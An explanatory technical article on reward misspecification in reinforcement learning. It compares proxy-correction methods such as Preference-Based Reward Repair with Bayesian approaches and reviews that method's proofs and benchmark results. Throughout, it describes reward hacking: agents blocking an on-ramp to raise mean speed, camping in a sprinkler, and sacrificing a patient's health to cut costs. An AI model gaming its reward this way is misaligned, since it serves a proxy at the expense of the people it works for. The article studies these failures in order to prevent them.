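# Correcting a Specified Reward Function or Keeping a Distribution over Reward Functions

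## The specified reward function and two ways of handling its errors

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent, such as a robot or a program, by scoring what it does. A person writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each step of the agent's behaviour, and a learning algorithm searches for behaviour with a high total. This works well when the score is what people care about, as in a board game with a clear winner. In other tasks, the reward function usually only approximates what the person wants, and an agent can score very well on it while doing badly at what the person wanted.

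Researchers handle errors in a specified reward function in two broad ways. Some methods correct the approximate function to produce a single better one. Bayesian methods instead treat what the person wants as unknown and keep a probability distribution over the reward functions that might express it.

### States, actions and returns

On a simulated highway with an on-ramp, some cars follow a model of human driving and a learning agent controls the rest. The state of the road is roughly where the cars are and how fast they move, and at every moment the agent chooses an action. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses a version in which the agent receives 50 numbers about the traffic and outputs ten numbers that control its cars, 300 times in a run.

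A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the odds of each action, in every state. One run of a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The reward function r(s, a, s′) gives a number to each step of it: the agent was in state s, took action a and arrived in state s′. The sum of these numbers along a trajectory τ is its return:

R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

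Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less; at γ = 1 the return is a plain sum. Most environments are partly random, so a policy's score is its expected return, the average return over the trajectories it might produce. The best policy for a reward function is the one with the highest expected return.

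The principal is the person or group whose wishes the agent should serve. The true reward function would score behaviour exactly as the principal would, but the agent never observes it. The agent instead gets a proxy reward function, or proxy, which the principal or a designer writes.

A proxy is misspecified when its best policy earns a lower expected return on the true reward function than the best possible policy does. A proxy can therefore have the wrong numbers without being misspecified. For example, doubling every true reward leaves the best policies unchanged. Whether a proxy is misspecified also depends on the environment. A driving proxy can omit a term for ice without harm if the roads never freeze. Researchers call it reward hacking when the agent scores well on the proxy and badly on the true reward function.

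### Why mean speed blocks a ramp

The highway example comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four environments with misspecified rewards to study reward hacking. The principal wants short commutes, and the proxy is the mean speed of all the cars. This seems sensible, since people get home sooner when traffic moves. But an agent can maximise mean speed by parking its car on the on-ramp. As *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes, the cars behind it then cannot merge, and the cars already on the highway keep going at full speed.

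In an invented example, forty cars are on the highway and ten are on the ramp. If the ten merge, the highway slows and all fifty cars travel at 15 metres per second. If the ten stay blocked, they travel at zero while the other forty travel at 30, for a mean of 24. Blocking the ramp therefore gives a much higher mean speed, but the ten blocked drivers never finish their commutes. A stationary car can lower the mean speed only so far, because its speed cannot fall below zero, while its commute time grows with every second it waits. Mean speed and commute time tend to improve together in ordinary traffic, but maximising mean speed creates a situation in which one improves while the other gets worse.

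The researchers could have specified commute time as the reward in this simulation, but they hold it back as the true reward function so that they can measure the damage done by the specified one. Outside such experiments, designers often have no such simple quantity to specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The robot's reward has to be a function of its sensor readings, and it is unclear which function of camera images and joint angles measures whether a table is clean.

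Designers also misjudge how rewards add up over time. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) report that the experts they observed typically judged how good each single action was in each state, whereas the learning algorithm maximises the cumulative sum of rewards. In the ramp example, more speed for more cars looks like an improvement at any one moment, and the problem appears only over the whole run.

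Even a designer who knows the exact measure may have reason not to use it. Booth and colleagues point out that such a measure is often sparse, for instance 1 for success and 0 for everything else, which makes it hard for agents to learn from. Experts therefore substitute a denser reward that gives some credit along the way, and tune it by hand. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, trace misspecification partly to users' incorrect beliefs about the agent and their limited ability to predict what it will do.

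Experts seem to make these errors too. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) drew up eight simple sanity checks for reward functions, applied them to published work on self-driving cars, and found flaws almost everywhere.

The usual remedy is to train an agent, watch what it does, edit the reward function and train again. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that this loop is slow and depends on skills that many experts in medicine or traffic planning lack. Both families of methods replace the loop with a more systematic procedure, which requires evidence about the true reward function and a rule for interpreting that evidence.

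### Preferences as evidence

A common kind of evidence is a preference, a judgement that one of two trajectories is better. It asks little of the principal, who has to recognise good behaviour without being able to score it or perform it. To get from such answers to a reward function, a method needs a model of how people answer. Nearly everyone uses the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

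P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in return. If the returns are equal, the chance of preferring τ₁ is 50%. If the return of τ₁ is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. The model allows for mistakes, which become less likely as the difference grows. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other.

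The formula depends only on the difference in return, so adding the same amount to both returns changes nothing, and no number of answers can determine the zero point. The scale of the rewards does matter, because it represents how reliable the principal is. Multiplying all rewards by five raises the 88% to near certainty.

People's choices are noisier than the model predicts, but the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it as a useful approximation that often works well. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the model because human raters make some errors however obvious the right answer is. They assumed a 10% chance that the rater responds at random, which lowers the 88% to about 84% and limits the probability of any answer to 95%.

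The simplest way to use the model is to find the reward function that makes the recorded answers most probable. This is done by minimising a loss, the sum of −log P(answer) over all the comparisons. The result is a point estimate, which is a single best guess with no measure of its uncertainty.

### One correction, or a distribution

A correcting method starts from the proxy and writes

r(s, a, s′) = proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

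where g is the correction term, a learned function added to the proxy to bring it closer to the true reward function. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note, there is no loss of generality in this. Any true reward function has this form, since g can be whatever the difference happens to be. The equation therefore assumes nothing by itself, and all the assumptions sit in how a method learns g: which evidence it collects, and how strongly it holds g near zero where the evidence is silent. On the ramp, a good g would be strongly negative for steps in which an automated car stands still and blocks the others, and could be close to zero for most other steps. The hope is that such a correction is simpler than the whole reward function and takes fewer answers to learn. Once the method has its g, the agent acts on the sum as if it were the truth.

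A Bayesian method writes

P(r | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | r) × P(r)

P(r) is the prior, the probability of each candidate reward function r before any evidence. P(evidence | r) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing this evidence if r were the true reward function. When the evidence is preferences, the Bradley-Terry formula can supply the likelihood. The posterior is the product of the prior and the likelihood, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

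Suppose there are only two candidate reward functions for the ramp, mean speed and commute time. Mean speed has a prior probability of 80% because the designer wrote it, and commute time has 20%. The principal compares a run in which the ramp is blocked with one in which the cars merge, and chooses merging. The blocked run's reward is 2 higher under mean speed, and the merging run's is 2 higher under commute time. The principal had a 12% chance of choosing merging if mean speed was right and an 88% chance if commute time was, so the posterior for commute time rises from 20% to 65%. A second, independent choice of merging raises it to 93%. A method that kept only the more likely candidate would have switched to commute time after the first answer and discarded the remaining 35% probability of mean speed.

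Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the basic argument for keeping a distribution over reward functions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour, and they argue that this behaviour usually provides too little evidence to identify just one. In their example, an expert keeps returning to a state that sometimes leads by chance to two others. The expert's behaviour would look the same whichever of the three states held the reward.

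The same rule can also apply to other kinds of evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each thing a person does as a choice from a set of options. The probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with the reward of the robot behaviour it stands for. A comparison is a choice between two trajectories, and a demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories the person could have shown. Switching a robot off is a choice between letting it do what it was about to do and having it do nothing more. When the options are two trajectories, their formula is the Bradley-Terry model with an added factor β for how rational the person is.

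A distribution is harder to compute than a point estimate, and it does not always change what the agent does. Ramachandran and Amir prove that a policy which maximises expected return over the posterior is the best policy for the posterior's mean reward function. This is because a fixed policy's expected return is linear in the rewards, so averaging over reward functions first and planning afterwards gives the same result. After one answer on the ramp, such an agent would plan on a single reward function, 65% commute time plus 35% mean speed. The spread of the posterior matters only if the agent uses it for something else, such as asking another question where the candidates disagree, or risk-averse planning, which means choosing the policy that does well even under the less favourable of the plausible reward functions.

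Methods that correct a specified reward function and methods that keep a distribution over reward functions can require the same input from people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see it as an advantage of correction that the principal provides one reward function instead of a full prior. But *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) also starts from one proxy reward function, which it treats as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environments the designer had in mind. If those environments contained grass and dirt but no lava, the proxy leaves the true reward for lava uncertain, and a risk-averse robot avoids lava. A correction method given the same proxy would initially accept its value for lava and change it only if a person's answer gave it reason to.

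Preference-Based Reward Repair, the method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, learns g by comparing the agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy, a known and often imperfect policy such as an imitation of human driving. Residual reward models learn the same kind of term from preferences with the standard loss. Laidlaw and colleagues leave the proxy unchanged and limit how far the agent may move from a reference policy. Among Bayesian methods, successors to inverse reward design collect further proxies, answers to questions or expectations about the agent's behaviour from the designer. Other methods keep a posterior over reward models learned from preferences, or approximate one with an ensemble of separately trained models, whose disagreement is a rough measure of uncertainty. In assistance games, the uncertainty is part of the problem's definition, because the person and the agent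 act in the same environment to maximise the person's reward function, which only the person knows.

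## How Preference-Based Reward Repair corrects a proxy

A proxy that is wrong in only a few situations can still lead to very bad behaviour. Mean speed, for example, is a poor proxy mainly when stationary cars block the ramp. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) for proxies like this. The method uses preferences to find behaviour that the proxy scores too highly, then lowers the reward for that behaviour. It is meant to leave the rest of the proxy unchanged.

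### One round of repair

The principal supplies a proxy and a reference policy. Besides an imitation of human driving, the reference policy can be a set of hand-written rules or a policy that people used before. The correction g starts at zero everywhere, so at first the corrected reward is simply the proxy. Each round then has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current corrected reward, proxy + g.
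2. Run that policy several times, and run the reference policy several times.
3. Show the principal pairs of runs, one from each policy, and record which run the principal prefers.
4. Refit g to all the answers so far, and start again.

In the highway task, 19 runs of each policy give 361 pairs per round. The correction g is a neural network. Each refit starts from new random weights and uses all the answers so far, so an early mistake in g persists only if the answers still support it.

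On the ramp, the first trained policy blocks merging traffic, but the reference policy, which imitates human driving, does not. The principal prefers the runs in which cars merge, and this shows where the proxy went wrong. If both runs in a pair came from the trained policy, both would block the ramp, and the principal's choice would reveal little about merging. The reference policy therefore doesn't have to be good, as long as it avoids the fault that the proxy encourages.

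### What each part of the loss prevents

The refit in step 4 minimises a loss with three parts. The first is the standard preference loss:

L_pref = −Σ [(1 − μ) log P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) + μ log P(τ₂ preferred to τ₁)]

The sum runs over all recorded pairs. The label μ is 0 if the principal prefers τ₁, 1 if the principal prefers τ₂, and ½ for a tie. The probabilities come from the Bradley-Terry model, using returns under the corrected reward. (The paper prints this formula without the minus sign. Minimising that version would make the recorded answers as improbable as possible.)

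This part prevents g from contradicting the principal's preferences, but many choices of g satisfy it. Suppose the principal prefers a merging run to a blocked run that the proxy scores higher. Only the difference between the two returns matters, so g can fit this preference by lowering the blocked run's reward or raising the merging run's. The merging run came from the reference policy, so raising its reward encourages the agent to copy that policy, including its faults.

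The other two parts settle this. The full loss is

L = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻

L⁺ = the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)² over pairs that the proxy ranks as the principal does

L⁻ = the average of g(preferred run)² over all other pairs

Here g(τ) is the total correction along a run, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

L⁺ prevents needless changes where the proxy already ranks two runs correctly. Training on the preference loss alone would keep widening the gap between their rewards, because the logistic function never reaches 1 and a wider gap always reduces the loss a little further. The assumption behind L⁺ is that a proxy which ranks two runs correctly also rewards them correctly. This is often false, since a proxy can exaggerate a run's value and still rank it above a worse one.

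When the proxy ranks two runs in the wrong order, L⁻ penalizes g for raising the preferred run's reward. It puts no penalty on the rejected run, so lowering that run's reward is the way to fit the preference with the least penalty.

Both penalties square the total correction over a run, not the correction at each step. Corrections of +5 at one step and −5 at another step of the same run cancel out and add nothing to either penalty. As written, the penalties keep the returns of whole runs near their proxy values but do not guarantee small corrections at individual steps.

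This design suits a proxy that gives too much reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call a proxy overly optimistic if it gives every step at least its true reward, and they argue that over-optimism underlies most known examples of reward hacking. In one example, a racing agent loops through checkpoints to collect points and never finishes the race. But a proxy can also be too low in places, where g must be able to rise. Both penalty weights therefore equal 10 divided by the number of recorded pairs that the proxy ranks correctly, so the penalties shrink as answers accumulate and this number grows.

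Independent work gives some support for treating the two directions differently. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient, the usual way to train language models by reinforcement, in a simplified case with a single prompt and exact gradients. Policy gradient shifts probability towards outputs that score above the current average. An output whose proxy reward is below the policy's initial average generally gains no probability, so underrating it usually does no harm. The exception is the output with the highest true reward, because underrating it can hide the best option. Rewards that are too high do more damage. They can cause reward hacking, and even a moderately high reward for a poor output can slow training. Shang and colleagues also prove that an output of middling reward can hold a policy back for an arbitrarily long time if it starts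 out more likely than the best output. Raising the reward of a mediocre reference run risks creating that situation.

### One answer that is enough

An example with four outcomes shows the effect of L⁻. The agent makes a single choice, which leads to one of the outcomes. The reference policy always picks the third outcome. The principal's answers are noiseless, meaning they always favor the outcome with the higher true value.

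| Outcome | True value | Proxy | After lowering the first by 8 | After raising the third by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Third (reference) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Fourth | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

An agent trained on the proxy picks the first outcome, which is worthless. The principal compares it with the third and prefers the third. To fit this preference, g has to close a gap of 7 between their proxy rewards. If g does this by lowering the first outcome's reward, the agent next picks the fourth outcome, which is the best available, so a single comparison is enough to correct its choice.

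If g raises the third outcome's reward instead, it fits the answer equally well, but the agent switches to the third outcome. From then on, the agent and the reference policy both choose that outcome, so every later comparison is between the third outcome and itself and provides no information.

The preference loss alone can lead to this second result. If each outcome has its own adjustable correction, gradient descent on L_pref lowers the first outcome's reward and raises the third's by equal amounts. Once each has changed by 5, the first is at 5 and the third is at 8, equal to the fourth, and the model gives the principal's answer a probability of 95%. Any further training makes the third outcome's reward the highest. L⁻ prevents this by penalizing the third outcome's correction, g. At a weight of 10, the penalty is 10g², which has a slope of 20g, while raising the third outcome's reward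 reduces the preference loss at a rate of at most 1. The correction therefore settles below 0.05, and nearly all the change is in the first outcome's reward.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generalise the example to n outcomes. PBRR still needs only one answer. A method that chooses pairs at random but updates the reward by the same rule has a 2/n chance of including the overrated outcome each time, so it needs n/2 answers on average, or 50 for a hundred outcomes. This is a weak baseline, since most methods would at least test what the agent currently does. The result also holds only if lowering the reward for one outcome is enough to correct the proxy.

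### Settling for better than the reference

The same procedure fails when the proxy values are 10, 5, 3 and 8, the true values are 0, 9, 3 and 4, and the reference policy again picks the third outcome.

The first round goes as before. The principal prefers the third outcome to the first, g lowers the first outcome's value below 3, and the agent moves to the fourth. In the second round the principal prefers the fourth outcome, whose true value is 4, to the third, whose true value is 3. The proxy ranks them in the same order, so L⁺ keeps both values unchanged. Every later round repeats this comparison with the same result. The second outcome, with a true value of 9, is never compared because neither policy picks it.

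The proxy undervalues the best outcome here, which is the exception that Shang and colleagues identify, but the failure can also occur when nothing is undervalued. With proxy values of 20, 9, 3 and 12, no outcome scores below its true value, and the agent still settles on the fourth outcome. The failure requires only an overrated outcome that is better than the reference. Comparisons with a fixed reference can show that the agent's behaviour is worse than the reference, but not that it is worse than something neither policy does.

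Noisy answers would carry slightly more information than noiseless ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a principal whose true values for the fourth and third outcomes are 4 and 3 prefers the fourth 73% of the time, whereas the corrected values of 8 and 3 imply a rate above 99%. Over many repetitions, the preference loss would move the corrected values closer together, and if the fourth outcome's value fell below 5, the agent would try the second outcome. Whether it falls that far depends on how the fit divides the change between the third and fourth outcomes.

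### A set of policies that could still be best

A more dependable remedy is to ask about behaviour that remains uncertain. PBRR has an optional fallback that does this, which it takes from Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*. In their setting, a learner runs two policies in each round, one run of each, and receives a single answer about which run is better. They assume that the return of a run is a weighted sum of d features:

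R(τ) = φ(τ)·w

The learner can measure the features φ(τ) but does not know the true weights w. On the highway, the features might be total speed and total time waiting on the ramp. The answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. The learner also knows upper limits W on the size of the weights and B on the size of the features.

After each answer the learner computes its best estimate of the weights, wₜ, along with a confidence set of all the weight vectors that lie close enough to it. The measure of closeness depends on the comparisons so far, which enter through the matrix

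V = κλI + Σ xxᵀ

where x is the difference in features between the two runs in a comparison and λ is a small constant that stabilises the estimate. In directions that many comparisons have tested, the confidence set is narrow, and in untested directions it is wide. The number κ measures how flat the logistic function becomes at the largest possible difference in return. When two runs differ greatly, the answer is almost certain in advance and reveals little about the size of the difference, so a larger κ makes the set wider. The learner chooses a small error probability δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ the true weights stay inside the set in every round.

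The learner then works out which policies could still be best. A policy π remains in this group if, for every other policy π′,

(φ(π) − φ(π′))·wₜ + γ‖φ(π) − φ(π′)‖ ≥ 0

Here φ(π) stands for the average features of π's runs. The first term is the estimated lead of π over π′, which is negative if π is behind. The second is a margin for uncertainty, which is large when V contains little evidence about how the two policies differ. The learner drops a policy only when another policy's estimated lead over it exceeds the margin. Of the policies that remain, it compares the two whose difference is most uncertain.

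If each outcome in the failed example had its own feature, no comparison would have tested the second outcome, so it would remain in the group and any pair that included it would be more uncertain than the pairs without it. The principal would therefore soon see the second outcome, and would prefer it.

A confidence set represents the learner's remaining uncertainty, but it needs no prior and assigns no probabilities to the weight vectors inside it. It is therefore intermediate between a single corrected reward and a Bayesian posterior over reward functions.

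### The regret bounds and what they leave out

Pacchiano and colleagues measure performance by cumulative regret. Each round adds the average shortfall of the two policies compared with the best possible policy π*:

Regret = Σ [J(π*) − ½J(π₁) − ½J(π₂)]

where J is true expected return. If the learner knows how the environment responds to actions, regret over T rounds grows roughly as d√T, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on W, B and κ. Four times as many rounds only double the total, so the average regret per round falls towards zero.

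PBRR uses this machinery when the setting C₁ is above zero. In each round, the algorithm checks whether the trained policy and the reference policy are both among the policies that could still be best. It also checks whether C₁ times the uncertainty about their difference exceeds the uncertainty about the most uncertain pair in that group. If both conditions hold, the principal compares the trained policy with the reference as usual. Otherwise, the principal compares the most uncertain pair.

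Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that for C₁ ≥ 1 the regret of this variant is larger than the earlier bound by at most a factor of order C₁. With a known environment it grows roughly as C₁d√T. If the learner also has to estimate how the environment works, the bound is of the order

C₁ · (κd√T + H^(3/2)√(|S||A|dTH) + H|S|√(|A|dTH))

where H is the number of steps in a run, |S| the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Both results assume linear returns in known features, answers that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and known limits W and B. The second also requires finite numbers of states and actions, which rules out a highway whose state consists of 50 continuous numbers.

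Neither bound depends on the quality of the proxy. The bounds show that a learner who starts from a proxy and a reference policy loses at most a constant factor in the guarantee. The main reason to repair a proxy is to need fewer answers, but the bounds do not show that a good proxy reduces that number.

A small test shows how loose the first bound is. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated three random problems with six states, three actions and four steps, small enough to list all 729 policies. They built the proxies so that each one's best policy fell in the bottom quarter by true return. Over 50,000 rounds, with C₁ set to 1, 2 and 5, regret in the second half grew more slowly than √T, which is consistent with the theorem. With the theorem's margin γ, though, the algorithm would not have eliminated any policies in a feasible number of rounds. They therefore scaled γ down sharply, to the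 smallest value that kept the best policy in the group in at least 99% of rounds on separate trial runs. Choosing γ this way requires knowing the best policy in advance. The test also refitted g with the preference loss alone, so it did not test the two penalties.

The main experiments use a version of PBRR that sets C₁ to zero and is not covered by the regret bounds. It never computes the set of policies that could still be best, keeps no record of uncertainty, and always compares the trained policy with the reference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that computing this set is intractable for complex, non-linear reward functions.

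No bound of order √T can cover the algorithm used in the experiments unless its reference policy is already optimal. The reference policy runs in every round, and its shortfall from the best policy has half the weight in that round's regret. If that shortfall is Δ in expected return, total regret over T rounds is at least TΔ/2, however good the trained policy becomes. This regret accrues during training and does not make the final policy worse, but it means that the bounds describe a different algorithm.

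### No worse than the reference policy

For the version with C₁ = 0, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues separately prove that whenever the trained policy is the same as in the previous round, its true expected return is at least that of the reference policy.

The proof uses "regret" in another sense, for a single run. At each step, the regret is the difference between the best expected return from the current state and the best expected return after the action the agent took. The regret of a run is the discounted sum of these differences. It measures the quality of the decisions and is not affected by luck. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) illustrates this with two stretches of behaviour that both have a return of −2. One of them has a regret of 4. A model based on regret predicts that people will tend to prefer the other, while a model based on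 return predicts an even split.

The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- The principal always prefers the run with less regret and never makes a mistake.
- The comparisons cover every run that either policy could produce.
- The corrected reward ranks every recorded pair as the principal did.
- The penalty weights fade to zero, and all runs start in the same state.

If the trained policy has not changed since the last round, the record already contains every pairing of its runs with those of the reference policy. The trained policy is the best one for the corrected reward, so its runs have zero regret by that reward, and no reference run can have less. The corrected reward ranks these pairs as the principal did, so none of the trained policy's runs has more true regret than any reference run. A policy's average regret equals its shortfall from the best possible return, so the trained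 policy's true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. This guarantee also excludes reward hacking under two formal definitions that compare a policy with a reference.

This is a minimum standard, and even the failed example meets it. The agent there settles on an outcome with a true value of 4, compared with 3 for the reference and 9 for the best outcome. The theorem also does not establish that the policy will ever stop changing.

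But the argument implies a stronger result than the theorem states. If the agent's worst run has no more regret than the reference policy's best run, then the agent must be optimal whenever the reference policy occasionally produces an optimal run. In the failed example, a reference policy that chose at random among the four outcomes would eventually lead to a comparison of the second with the fourth, and the agent would switch to the second. This fits the view of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues that the range of situations and actions a reference policy covers matters more than how well it performs. In a task with hundreds of steps, though, a random policy would almost never produce an optimal run, and no set of comparisons of practical size would include one.

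The assumption about regret has some support. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did. That evidence concerns short segments of behaviour, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say it is unclear whether people also judge whole runs by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* shows that regret and return give the same preferences when the environment is deterministic and both runs start in the same state and continue to the end of the task. Both four-outcome examples meet these conditions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also points out that return remains the simpler basis for learning a reward function.

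The main experiments meet only some of these conditions. They use C₁ = 0 and fading penalties, but a simulated principal gives noisy answers based on return, the comparisons cover a limited sample of runs, and training does not always find the best policy for the corrected reward. The evidence for the tested version is therefore its measured performance.

### The reasons for avoiding a prior

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't ask the principal for a prior because people can find it hard to provide one, and a prior learned from data may be brittle. Both reasons are plausible. To illustrate the first, a traffic planner can write down "mean speed" much more easily than a probability for every possible trade-off between speed, waiting time and safety. However, the paper states both reasons in a single sentence and tests neither.

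They also object on computational grounds. The methods with strong guarantees need precise measures of uncertainty, and it is unclear how to obtain these for complex reward functions. Rougher approximations have brought modest gains in work on language models.

Because a prior is hard to state, a method can reasonably avoid asking for one. It can still account for uncertainty with a confidence set, which needs no prior. PBRR drops the confidence set in its main experiments because of the computation it requires.

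Later work by two of the same researchers is consistent with this. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, again learn a reward function from preferences, but they restrict it to a weighted sum of a few features that language models propose. The runs to compare are imaginary, each a list of feature totals, so nobody has to train a policy to produce them. Tracking uncertainty about such a simple reward function takes little computation, and the method uses that uncertainty to choose every question. When answers are noiseless, for example, it searches for pairs of imaginary runs that the weight vectors not yet ruled out rank differently, and asks about the pair with the widest disagreement.

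## Preference-Based Reward Repair on four benchmarks

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR without its optional fallback on four simulated tasks and hid the true reward function from the agent in each. Three of the tasks come from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*: setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, dosing insulin and managing highway traffic. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced the fourth, a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes.

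### The tasks and their proxies

| Task | What the principal wants | Error in the proxy | Reference policy | Answers per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Good health and economic outcomes at a low political cost | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Imitation of governments' strategies | 6,241 |
| Insulin | Low health risk for a patient with type 1 diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment first | Imitation of a few runs of a standard controller | 1,521 |
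| Traffic | Short commutes | Rewards mean speed | Imitation of a few runs of a human-driving model | 361 |
| Tomato grid | Every tomato watered | Also rewards standing in a sprinkler | Policy trained to water only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

In the pandemic task, the agent receives 312 numbers about a simulated population and decides each day of a 192-day run whether to tighten, loosen or keep the restrictions. An agent trained on the proxy keeps restrictions strict even when infections are low. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* describes a subtler version, in which agents with larger neural networks tightened restrictions before there were clear signs of infection. This kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, which scores well on the proxy, but strict restrictions without a visible emergency may cause public unrest.

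In the insulin task, the agent sees the last four hours of glucose readings and doses, and sets a new dose every five minutes. A run of 5,760 steps covers 20 simulated days. The true reward function is a standard measure of health risk. The proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin and hospital visits, so an agent that optimizes it sacrifices the patient's health. Which function counts as "true" depends on whose wishes the agent should serve. In the original task, the principal was a patient who could not afford the safest treatment, so expected cost was the true reward and health risk was the proxy.

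The tomato grid is the easiest task to analyse. The robot earns true reward the first time it visits each of nine tomatoes. The proxy gives the same reward, plus extra for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. A robot trained on the proxy walks to the sprinkler and stays there. The rest of the proxy is right, so correcting the reward at the sprinkler repairs it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rearranged the tomatoes to make the task harder, and their reference policy visits only three of the nine.

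The PBRR experiments deliberately use weak reference policies. Unlike methods that keep the agent close to a reference policy, PBRR does not depend on that policy being good.

### Simulated answers

A program, rather than people, gave the preferences in these experiments. For each pair of runs, it computed the true returns and sampled a preference from the Bradley-Terry model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that paying experts for so many answers would cost too much. At one minute per comparison, a single round would take a person 6 hours in the traffic task and 104 hours in the pandemic task.

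The 6,241 answers in a pandemic round are about only 158 different runs, 79 from each policy, so they provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

All the methods that learn from answers fit the same Bradley-Terry model that generated those answers. A real principal could make mistakes that this model does not describe, such as overlooking the same side effect in every comparison, and the experiments cannot show how PBRR would perform given such mistakes.

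Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated choices between whole runs because summed reward poorly predicts people's choices between short segments. In the insulin task, however, whole runs were too long for the computer's memory, so the researchers cut each one into three segments of 1,920 steps and used summed reward to choose between segments, even though they advise against this model of human choice.

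These answers are also unrealistic because of how the program discounted rewards. It used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, and a segment lasts almost a week. If the discount restarts in each segment, about 94% of the weight falls on the first day. A doctor comparing two segments would be unlikely to weigh the first day so heavily.

### The rival methods

One comparison method learns a reward function from scratch, without the proxy, as Christiano and colleagues did. It trains an ensemble of five reward models on preference labels. In each round it collects up to 200 runs of its current policy, adds runs of the reference policy, and selects for labeling the pairs of runs on which the five models' predictions vary most.

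*Residual Reward Models* (2025) presents a rival method that, like PBRR, learns a correction to the proxy. The method uses only the standard preference loss, compares runs of its current policy with one another, and selects pairs by the disagreement among three models. Following the original code, the version in these experiments also limits the correction at each step to between −1 and 1, which may handicap the method where the proxy's error is larger.

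The remaining three comparison methods penalise the agent for departing from the reference policy. The first trains on the unchanged proxy with this penalty and uses no preference data. The second combines the penalty with a reward function learned from scratch, and the third combines it with a residual correction. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave all three an advantage by using the true reward function to choose the type and strength of the penalty.

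They write that PBRR itself never uses such privileged information. But they chose settings such as its network size by testing them on comparisons that included runs of a policy trained on the true reward function. They tuned the from-scratch models the same way, so this does not clearly favour PBRR, though a real principal could not tune settings this way.

None of the methods compared keeps a full posterior over reward functions. The ensembles come closest, but the main comparison uses their disagreement only to choose questions, not to make the agent plan cautiously. The experiments therefore cannot show whether correcting a proxy works better than a Bayesian method that treats the same proxy as evidence. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left out such Bayesian methods because they think these tasks don't meet the methods' assumptions. For example, they interpret inverse reward design as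 assuming that the proxy already leads to nearly optimal behaviour.

### Results in the four tasks

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues rescale the true return so that the reference policy scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward function scores 1. On this scale, the agents trained on uncorrected proxies in *Correlated Proxies* would score about −1.3 on the tomato grid, −1.8 in the pandemic task, −18 in the insulin task and −41 in traffic, although that paper used a different tomato layout and some different reference policies.

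After two rounds of answers, PBRR scored substantially higher than every competing method in the pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks. In the traffic task, it only tied with learning from scratch. By the end of the experiments, it matched or beat every competing method in all four tasks, and it always did better than its reference policy.

PBRR was also more stable, though Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do not report this advantage for the insulin task. Some other methods eventually reached the same score, but their performance rose and fell as they received more answers. This is a serious practical problem because a principal who cannot measure the true return does not know whether the latest round made the agent better or worse. The main plots understate the problem because they count any score below −1 as −1, so a much lower score reduces a method's average no more than a score of −1 does.

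Several methods seem able to find the necessary correction in the traffic task. When the researchers rewarded the from-scratch learner for visiting states whose reward was uncertain, it tied with PBRR after a single round, but this bonus did not close the early gap in the other three tasks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that broad exploration is less useful where most behaviour is bad. For example, many ways of dosing insulin harm the patient, and comparing them reveals little about good treatment.

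The first results came from only three repetitions with different random seeds. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then ran six more, for a total of nine, of PBRR and the four comparison methods that learn from answers. They ran no more of the method that adds a penalty to the unchanged proxy. The new repetitions covered fewer rounds than the first three on every benchmark except the tomato grid.

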